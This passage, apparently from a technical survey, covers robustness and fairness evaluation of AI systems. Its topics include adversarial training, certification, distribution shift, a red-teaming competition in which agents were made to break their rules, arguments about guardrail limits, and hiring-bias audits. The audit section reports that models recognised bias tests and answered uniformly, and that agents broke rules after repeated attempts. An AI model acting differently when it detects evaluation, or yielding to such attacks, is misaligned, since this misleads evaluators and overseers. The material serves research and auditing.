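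This rule has clear advantages over a standard of "appropriate". Two auditors with the same data will get the same number, and applicants can read that number. The rule also covers combinations of race and sex, so it can reveal disparities that separate checks of race and sex would miss. But the law doesn't cover age or disability, and the ratio has several technical weaknesses.

The ratio depends partly on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women to the next round has a ratio of 0.92, which looks harmless, but it rejects 10% of women and 2% of men, a fivefold difference. The ratio also ignores sample size. A tool that selects three of ten women and five of ten men has a ratio of 0.6, but selecting two more women would close the gap. The federal guidelines allow for this by considering small numbers and statistical significance.

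Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, two groups can have equal shares above the median but very unequal shares invited to interview.

Choosing a metric also means choosing between fairness criteria, because an impact ratio of 1 is demographic parity. In Napolitano's invented example, 50 of 100 candidates with blue shoes are qualified, as are 20 of 100 with red shoes. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified candidates and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group satisfies equalised odds exactly. It recommends 40 + 5 = 45 blue-shoe candidates and 16 + 8 = 24 red-shoe candidates, so the impact ratio is 24/45, or about 0.53. If it recommended 30 people from each group, the ratio would be 1, but at least ten of the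 recommended red-shoe candidates would be unqualified.

The impact ratio is still useful because an auditor can calculate it from selection records alone. Error rates require knowing who was really qualified, and employers rarely know this about people they rejected. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a much weaker basis for a final judgment.

### Questions that regulation creates for research

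European providers will need evidence that their systems' robustness is "appropriate", but researchers have not agreed on what that evidence should be. A provider could compare its system with the best available ones, with the human process it replaces, or with a limit on expected harm. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, a triage system might be more robust than any competitor but still do worse than nurses when a hospital changes its equipment. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make results comparable. But a benchmark score is evidence of an appropriate level only after field studies have linked it to errors or harm in actual use.

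Who should set the thresholds is also unsettled. The drafts leave much of this to providers, who know their systems best but profit from lenient limits. Standards bodies could set common limits, but their members are technical experts without a mandate to decide how much inequality is acceptable. Courts have more legitimacy but decide one case at a time, often years later. If authorities gave them access, researchers could at least compare the tolerances in providers' bias profiles with those that affected people or judges would accept for the same decisions.

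Whether passing a test predicts lawful conduct may be the hardest thing to establish. Following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act but not with discrimination law, so a provider could follow the bias standard and its customer could still lose a discrimination case. A better score also doesn't always mean a stronger legal position. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 may be able to justify its criteria, while one with a ratio of 1 breaks the law if it rejects even one applicant because she is a woman.

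To study whether test scores predict discrimination, researchers would need to follow many systems from testing into use and compare their scores with later findings of discrimination. Court cases alone are a poor sample because they include only systems that someone suspected of discrimination and had the means to challenge. Data on real-world outcomes would be better, but the draft European standard recommends collecting them without requiring it.

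## How far can robustness be achieved and proved?

The EU AI Act ties the appropriate level of robustness to the state of the art, so anyone applying the Act needs to know how robust the best systems are. Researchers know most about robustness to small, deliberate alterations to images, because they have measured it in much the same way since about 2017.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains a model on worst-case altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues define robustness by the average loss under the worst allowed change to each input, and they use adversarial training to minimise that loss. Each round of training first searches for the worst changes, then updates the model on the altered inputs.

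The inner search starts from a training image plus a small random change. For every pixel value, the computer works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss. It moves all the values a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any that have strayed more than ε from the original image, and repeats. In symbols,

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

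where x(t) is the image after t steps, ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and Π stands for the pulling back. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent. On a linear model, the search needs to find the direction only once, because the slopes have the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the slopes change as the image changes, so the search has to keep checking them.

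The outer update adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label y. The next search then attacks the updated model, so training does not rely only on attacks found against earlier versions.

Typical settings let the search change each value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, in ten moves of 2. A value can reach its limit in four moves, and the other six let the search reverse direction where an early move turned out badly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with this search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

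The method works only if the inner search finds changes close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images but with very similar losses, so the researchers concluded that an attack relying on the same slopes is unlikely to do much better. Later results support this conclusion. Their model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their own strongest attacks and 44% under a tougher set of attacks developed afterwards.

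### The best results on images

That battery, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank published defences. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

| Training | Year presented | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
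| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row is the record, which Bartoldson and colleagues set in 2024. They also fitted curves to many smaller training runs to estimate how accuracy under attack improves with computing power. The curves predict that this accuracy levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model needed. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain and assumes that nobody finds a better method, but it is still good evidence that more computing power alone will not solve the problem soon.

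In a small study by the same team, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fitted. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore be a bad sign, because the model would have to give labels that people reject.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually don't report how well an ordinary model would do on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models then listed on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. About half of the comparisons use a similar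 design because no figure exists for the same one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14 points, while the other two hardly change.

These averages include many old models. The record model is only one point less accurate than the ordinary model in the table, but it has the advantage of a much larger network and 300 million extra training images. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5%, almost six points more than the record model.

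Some of the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose one feature of an image indicates the right class 90% of the time and is too large to disguise, while a thousand faint features together indicate it 99% of the time but an attacker can reverse all of them. An ordinary model will use the faint features and reach 99% accuracy, but a robust model has to ignore them and so reaches only 90%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that accuracy and robustness conflict in this way for certain kinds of data, though nobody knows how much of the gap on real photographs this conflict causes.

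Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of untouched images right and no attacked ones, while the record model gets 93.7% and 73.7%. If attackers alter a share q of all images, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

73.7 × q > 5.8 × (1 − q)

or when q is above roughly 7%. A photo-sorting app will never face that many attacks, but a spam filter might. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. For a system that controls entry to a building, letting in one impostor may be worse than turning away a hundred employees.

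### Why weak tests make defences look strong

An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

A defence can make harmful changes to an input hard to find without removing them. Most attacks find these changes by following the gradient of the loss, so a component that makes the gradient close to zero or random leaves them no useful direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the component can often work around it, for example by estimating the gradient in another way.

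The leaderboard includes several defences that at first seemed much more robust. One with 91% ordinary accuracy scores 0.0% under AutoAttack, and two others, published at major conferences, score below 0.3%. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The second-placed model scored 75.3% under it, which would have been a record, but an attack adapted to the model's extra component reduced the score to 73.1%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, reports that the developers of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found published figures more than ten points too high.

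A result from November 2026 shows how difficult it can be to judge robustness. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) added small trainable components to an adversarially trained network and random noise to every input. The network's accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models rose from 47% to 76%, which beat the leaderboard's record with a far smaller network. Because the noise changes with each prediction, the attacker has to find one change to the input that works for most noise patterns. The attacker does this by averaging gradients over many random draws of the noise, and halving the squared error of this estimate takes twice as many draws.

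The team gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, which many earlier tests did not do. But part of the protection comes from the computation this averaging requires. Without a filter that smooths the images, the network scored 70%, and its accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws. When the team also switched off the noise, it scored 37%, less than before they added anything. Real attackers would face the noise, so the 76% still has some meaning. But it depends on the attacker's computing power, which makes it hard to compare with results for models that always give the same answer to the same input.

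### A guarantee from random noise

A proof of robustness covers all attacks of a given size, including those nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes one way to obtain such a proof, in which the system classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes a majority vote.

Developers first train a classifier on images with random noise, drawn for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To classify a new image, the system makes thousands of noisy copies, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. The votes also give a cautious estimate p of how likely the classifier is to give that answer under noise. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

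R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, called the L2 norm. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The reason is geometric. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r as well, and some copies leave the region in which the classifier answers "dog". The cloud loses the most dog votes if that region has a flat edge at right angles to the attacker's move. In that worst case the share of dog votes falls from p to

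Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

which reaches one half exactly when r = R. For a region of any other shape the loss is no greater, so "dog" keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than R.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 8,520 of 10,000 noisy copies "dog". Allowing for chance, p is at least 0.84 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is 0.99, so R is about 0.5. An attacker who moves the image by 0.25 could reduce the share of dog votes to 69% at worst.

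Cohen and colleagues used this method to train an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. This means that for almost half of the test images, the answer was right and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter it. That radius is small for a whole photograph. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of one brightness step. RobustBench lets attackers move every ImageNet value by up to four steps, which gives a length of up to 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius.

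The computation needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the answer "dog", the radius in the example is only 1.6, because a sample of that size can't rule out rare failures. With ten times as many copies, it grows to 1.9. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise.

The certificate does not show that the answer is right, since a confident mistake also gets a large radius. It applies to one image at a time and only to the voting system, so the underlying classifier has no guarantee when used alone. The certificate also does not cover rotated photographs or patients from another hospital.

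Other methods of proof exist, and one has shown that a small network on the leaderboard withstands every change of up to 8/255 on 32.2% of test images. AutoAttack found no successful change on 32.6%. The true figure must lie between the two, so almost no uncertainty remains. The trade-off is that the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.7%.

### New hospitals and new cameras

Most systems encounter new conditions far more often than attacks. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, tests models on data from places or times missing from the training data. In its hospital benchmark, a model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Developers train the model on slides from three hospitals, adjust it on a fourth and test it on a fifth. A standard model correctly classified 93% of new patches from the training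 hospitals but only 70% from the fifth, where the slides looked different. The 70% figure varied by several percentage points between training runs. Because it has only one test hospital, the benchmark is evidence that such drops happen but can't establish how large the drop would be at a sixth hospital.

Models that are more accurate on the original test data are often more accurate on new data too. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set in 2019 by repeating the original procedure, the models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking hardly changed. John Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on a range of shifts, including photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. On suitably scaled axes, accuracy under the old and new conditions fell close to a straight line. Developers can therefore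 expect that raising a model's accuracy on the original data will also raise it under many shifts. A method should be credited with improving robustness only if it raises accuracy under the new conditions above what the line predicts from the model's accuracy under the old ones.

The hospital benchmark is one exception to this pattern. Models with nearly the same accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at the new one. A hospital that picks the model with the best published accuracy may therefore get one of the worst for its own patients.

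Some large pretrained models handle unfamiliar data much better than earlier models with similar accuracy on standard tests. In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and captions from the web. It matched an older classifier on ImageNet, at 76%, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60% and the older classifier 25%. The variety of the training data probably explains much of this difference, though the web images may already have included many sketches. Later work found that training CLIP further on a specific task can remove part of its advantage, and many companies use such models this way.

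The advantage of pretraining on the web doesn't extend to resisting attacks. Salvatore and colleagues measured how many independent directions an image can vary in while a model still confidently assigns it to the same class. Natural photographs of one kind of object vary in around 20 directions. For CLIP, the number was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was much the same whether the caption was real or nonsense. If the images a model classifies as "bedroom" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, then any picture is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust. This correlation doesn't prove that having more directions makes a model vulnerable, but that explanation is consistent with the failure of web pretraining to make models resistant to attack.

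When developers know in advance what will change, they can often prepare for it. Mamun and colleagues describe an algorithm that reconstructs a missing sensor's readings. It improved the recognition of physical activities on three public datasets.

### Language models under attack

Text has no pixel brightness to set limits on, so researchers mostly measure the robustness of language models by letting people attack them. In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which about 60,000 succeeded. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

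Attackers can try again after a failure, so a success rate of 3.3% per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The models have changed since then, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, so a safety report that gives only the rate per attempt can be misleading.

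### Vassilev's impossibility argument

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that developers cannot close all of these gaps. His article was released as a preprint in December 2025 and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. He adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

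In his model, an organisation has a policy on which prompts (messages to the AI system) to block, and a checker enforces it. The checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited, although Vassilev also offers a version for prompts of limited length. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding an irrelevant sentence to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that the policy should also block.
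2. There are only finitely many computer programs of at most n bits, and each prints at most one prompt. For some blocked prompts x, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits" must therefore be true.
3. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. Then a short program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
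4. That program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes very little space (20 bits for a million). It is shorter than n bits and prints x, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified.

There are therefore true statements that the checker can never verify. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. NIST presented the result in June 2026 as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

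This conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that print x, a prompt that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies unchanged to a policy of blocking every prompt, which is finite and which nobody can get past. To exclude this useless policy, a proof of Vassilev's conclusion would have to use the fact that a useful system must answer some prompts, which his proof doesn't do.

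A complete list of harmful prompts of limited length could exist in principle. Vassilev argues that nobody could check every possible prompt in practice, and he is right, because there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of just 100 lower-case letters and spaces. But one rule can cover a huge number of strings, so this count alone does not show that every set of rules has gaps.

His informal remarks about ambiguity are more convincing. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about locks in the same words, so a filter that sees only the words must either refuse the locksmith or help the burglar.

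### A stronger theorem, and what it means in practice

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit for a gatekeeper that must run or refuse each small program an AI assistant writes. No set of checkable rules can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For example, a program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if the puzzle has no solution. The limit holds for the same reason that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, which Alan Turing showed in 1936. Watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden action, but harmless behaviour so far doesn't prove that the next step will be harmless.

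A time limit makes the question answerable, but in the worst case the gatekeeper has to run the program for almost the whole time allowed. Accepting some unnecessary refusals is more useful. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, while the remaining safe programs may or may not be on the list. A company could, for example, accept only programs built from a few approved operations.

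He also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it and is not typical of programs in general. This is more reassuring about an assistant that makes accidental mistakes than about one that an attacker has manipulated, because attackers look for atypical cases.

Impossibility theorems are a poor guide to the size of a risk. A theorem that some attack exists applies both to a system where one attempt in 30 succeeds and to one where one in ten million does, yet the first is practically open to attack and the second may be safe enough for most uses. How much protection is enough also depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do and on whether attackers share what they find. According to NIST, a weakness found in one company's system is usually exploited soon afterwards in others that have it.

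Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no recipe. He advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks before others find them, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice would be good even without the theorem, since the competition results and the history of broken image defences support it more directly.

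### Open research questions

Researchers still choose which changes to defend against largely for mathematical convenience, as with the limit on pixel changes, and protection against one kind of change may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a model that resists small changes does not necessarily sort images as people do. Researchers could instead ask people which altered inputs should still get the same answer, and use their replies to decide which changes to defend against, but nobody has yet shown how to do this cheaply for thousands of tasks.

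Changes that nobody has thought of are even harder to test for. Testers can at least check whether a defence works beyond the cases it was built for by keeping some kinds of change secret from developers. If a system handles 3,000 random test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence, but only if future cases come from the same source. That condition doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the inputs or when the system is used in a new hospital. Measurements of a model's internal geometry, like those of Salvatore and colleagues, might one day reveal weaknesses that no test has triggered, but so far researchers have only compared them with known attacks.

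It is also unclear whether guarantees can scale to larger models. Randomised smoothing needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works for a network of any size, but certifying each answer requires thousands of runs. For language models, the main obstacle is that a proof needs an exact set of allowed input changes, and "all prompts with the same meaning" does not define one. Guarantees about what an agent may do look more promising than guarantees about what it may read, because a computer can check actions against a short list of permitted ones.

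After a model is released, it is hard to tell whether its answers are still right. A hospital can see at once that its images have become darker, but not whether its model has become less accurate, because the true diagnosis may take months. It would need to check about 180 cases by hand to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If doctors check only the cases with low confidence scores, they will miss mistakes with high confidence scores.

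## How far can fairness be measured and achieved?

Once someone has chosen a fairness criterion, developers can try to meet it by changing the training data, the training process, or how the finished model's scores turn into decisions. These methods need different information about people, which largely determines where each one is legal.

### Reweighting the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that cancels the link between group and outcome:

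weight = share expected if group and outcome were unrelated / share observed

In their example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women. Half of the applicants are women and the employer accepted 60% overall, so accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records if sex made no difference. They make up only 20%, so each accepted woman's record gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75, and the one rejected man 2. The weighted acceptance rate is then 60% for both sexes, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted records.

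The developer has to know the sex of everyone in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. The method guarantees nothing about the model's decisions, because men and women with the same outcome may still differ in other ways that the classifier picks up. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues found in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) that classifiers trained on corrected data often remained substantially unfair. Kowald and colleagues point out that changing the data mainly helps with selection rates and not with other criteria.

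### Adding a constraint to training

Agarwal and colleagues' own method builds the criterion into training. The developer sets a tolerance for the gap between groups, for example in selection rates, and the program looks for a classifier with a low value of

error + λ × (gap − tolerance)

where λ is a penalty. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the program adjusts it in rounds. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the two halves of the program as a learner and an auditor:

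1. The learner trains the classifier that has the lowest combined cost at the current penalty.
2. The auditor measures the gap and raises the penalty if the gap exceeds the tolerance.
3. They repeat this until neither can improve much, and the result is a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

Suppose only two classifiers are available. One has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 15 percentage points, and the other has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 3 points. The learner selects the first if the penalty is below 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, and the second if it is above. With a tolerance of 5 points, the best mixture uses the first classifier for one applicant in six and the second for the rest. This gives a gap of 5 points and an error rate of 11.7%.

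Like reweighting, this method requires data on people's groups only during training. But the trained system picks one of its classifiers at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. The method also can't enforce calibration or predictive parity, because those criteria condition on the prediction instead of the outcome.

### Setting separate cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues choose a separate cut-off score for each group without changing the model. For equal opportunity, a lender picks a target, such as approving 70% of the applicants who would repay, and finds the cut-off in each group that achieves it. It then tries other targets and keeps the most profitable one. Equalised odds usually requires two cut-offs per group, and the lender uses a weighted coin toss to decide on applicants who score between them.

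The lender can find the cut-offs from summary statistics alone, without retraining its model, but it must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the basic method also assumes that this information is correct and that the statistics contain no sampling error.

Hardt and colleagues calculated what each fairness criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and assuming that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds is expensive because the lender has to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group whose defaults it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues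 see one advantage in this, because the lender loses money from its poor predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

### What discrimination law allows

Separate cut-offs are the most direct way to meet a group criterion, but also the easiest to challenge in court. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though men have more accidents. Kamiran and Calders cite this ruling as a case in which the law requires equal treatment even though this reduces accuracy.

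Reweighting and constrained training are easier to defend because the finished model treats applicants with identical files the same way, whatever their group. But courts have hardly tested that argument, and a plaintiff could object that the developer still used race or sex to decide how the model would treat people.

Developers may also lack the data these methods need. US rules require lenders to ask about race for mortgages but generally forbid it for other credit. A credit-card company that follows these rules can't apply any of the three methods without guessing applicants' race. In the EU, the AI Act makes an exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which fits training better than routine use in every decision.

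### What fairness costs in accuracy

A fairness constraint can't make the most accurate possible rule more accurate, at least when accuracy is measured on the same labels. If two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, demographic parity forces even a classifier that could predict every outcome correctly to misclassify at least 15% of people. Equalised odds would not reduce this classifier's accuracy.

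Real classifiers produce uncertain scores, so small corrections for fairness reduce accuracy less. Kamiran and Calders explain that developers can first change the decisions about people closest to the cut-off, where the model's predictions are little better than guesses. Each change reduces accuracy more as developers move on to people with clearer scores.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by making models fairer in four settings. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San José had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out. The fourth setting used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

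The uncorrected models selected people in need much more often in some groups than in others. In Kansas, the share of white people in need whom the model selected was 40% to 100% higher than the share of Black people in need. The team then set a separate cut-off for each group using one period's data and tested the cut-offs on the next period's. This nearly closed the gap between Black and white people, while precision (positive predictive value) changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

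The researchers suggest that this worked because the programmes had few places. If people just above the cut-off have a 50% chance of needing help and people just below it have a 48% chance, replacing 40 of the first group with 40 of the second on a list of 500 loses 0.8 correct selections on average, or 0.16 percentage points of precision. Programmes with more places, or with data that predict need badly for some groups, would have to swap people whose chances differ more. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study was closer to that situation.

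A large loss of accuracy does not seem inevitable, but evidence from four programmes that all offered help can't show that such losses are rare. Some people can also lose out even when accuracy falls only slightly. The Kansas list still had 500 places, so each person the correction added displaced someone else.

### When the labels are biased

All of these figures depend on the recorded outcomes being right. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied for a job, half of each group were qualified, and recruiters hired all 50 of the qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. A classifier that copies the recruiters perfectly scores 100% against the record. One that selects every qualified applicant scores 90%, because the recruiters had rejected 20 of the women it selects. Measured against the applicants' actual qualifications, the second classifier is 100% accurate and the first is 90%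 accurate. A company that relied on the record would therefore wrongly conclude that fairness reduces accuracy by ten points.

The company can only know this if it has evidence about qualifications other than its own hiring decisions. Kowald and colleagues mention research that traces the trade-off to historical bias in the data, but add that nobody knows how to produce an ideal, unbiased dataset in practice. Binkyte and colleagues propose a causal model that separates acceptable effects of a protected attribute from unacceptable ones. For example, a medical system could use sex where it affects the risk of a disease, but not where it only affected which patients doctors referred for tests. This could preserve accuracy that a blanket constraint would lose, if people can agree on which effects are acceptable.

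A well-documented case of a bad label is a US health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

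The study used the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that the Black patients were sicker. If the hospital had chosen patients by illness, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

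The scores were well calibrated by race as predictions of cost, so a fairness audit that used the developer's own label would have revealed few problems. Reweighting or separate cut-offs would not have been the natural remedy. When the developer and the researchers changed the label to a combination of cost and health, the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score fell by 84%. The new label is still imperfect because records of illness also depend on access to doctors, and a patient without a diagnosis looks healthy.

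### Missing groups and small samples

To audit a system without demographic data, US researchers and regulators often estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of an equally large one, and the estimate puts 20% of each group in the other. The measured selection rates are then 46% and 34%, so the gap looks like 12 points instead of 20. This calculation assumes that errors in the race estimates are unrelated to who gets selected. Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that when the two are related, the estimate can also exaggerate a gap.

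Even perfect data soon run out when auditors combine attributes. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96 groups. Suppose that a recruiting tool wrongly rejects 8 of 20 qualified Black women over 50, or 40%, and 100 of 400 other qualified applicants, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 15 points is roughly

15 ± 196 × √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/400) = 15 ± 22

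so the true gap could be anything from 7 points in these women's favour to 37 points against them. To bring the margin down to 10 points, the auditor would need about 110 qualified women in the group instead of 20. An auditor who tests all 96 groups in the usual way should also expect around five false alarms even if the tool is perfectly fair.

When a group is small, auditors can combine data from several years or employers, or use statistical models that estimate its results partly from data on similar groups. These models assume that the groups are similar, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Corrections are also less reliable for small groups. In Rodolfa and colleagues' Kansas data, results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population, varied much more over time than those for Black people.

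### Hiring audits of language models

Researchers can test language models for bias despite the shortage of data by inventing applicants and swapping the names on their CVs, as economists have long done with real employers. The results also matter in court. In June 2026 a US federal judge let a class action go ahead against Workday, whose screening software is accused of discriminating by race, sex and age.

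Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from before the change.

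Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller differences between groups in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant. Job applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, with an interval from almost zero to 0.09. The advantage of being first on a list was about as large as the largest demographic effect.

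However, the models often recognised that they were being tested. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked openly about the purpose of such requests, the models said they were tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applications, where the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time. That makes their result more convincing, though their study used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

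Other outputs can point in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for instance. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from words the researchers had chosen to match stereotypes, so it measures how models respond to such words more than how they respond to women.

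### Dialect and advice

Names are a weak signal compared with how people write. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several language models short texts written by the defendants as the only evidence in imaginary trials. The models convicted 69% of defendants when the texts were in African American English and 62% when they were in standard American English.

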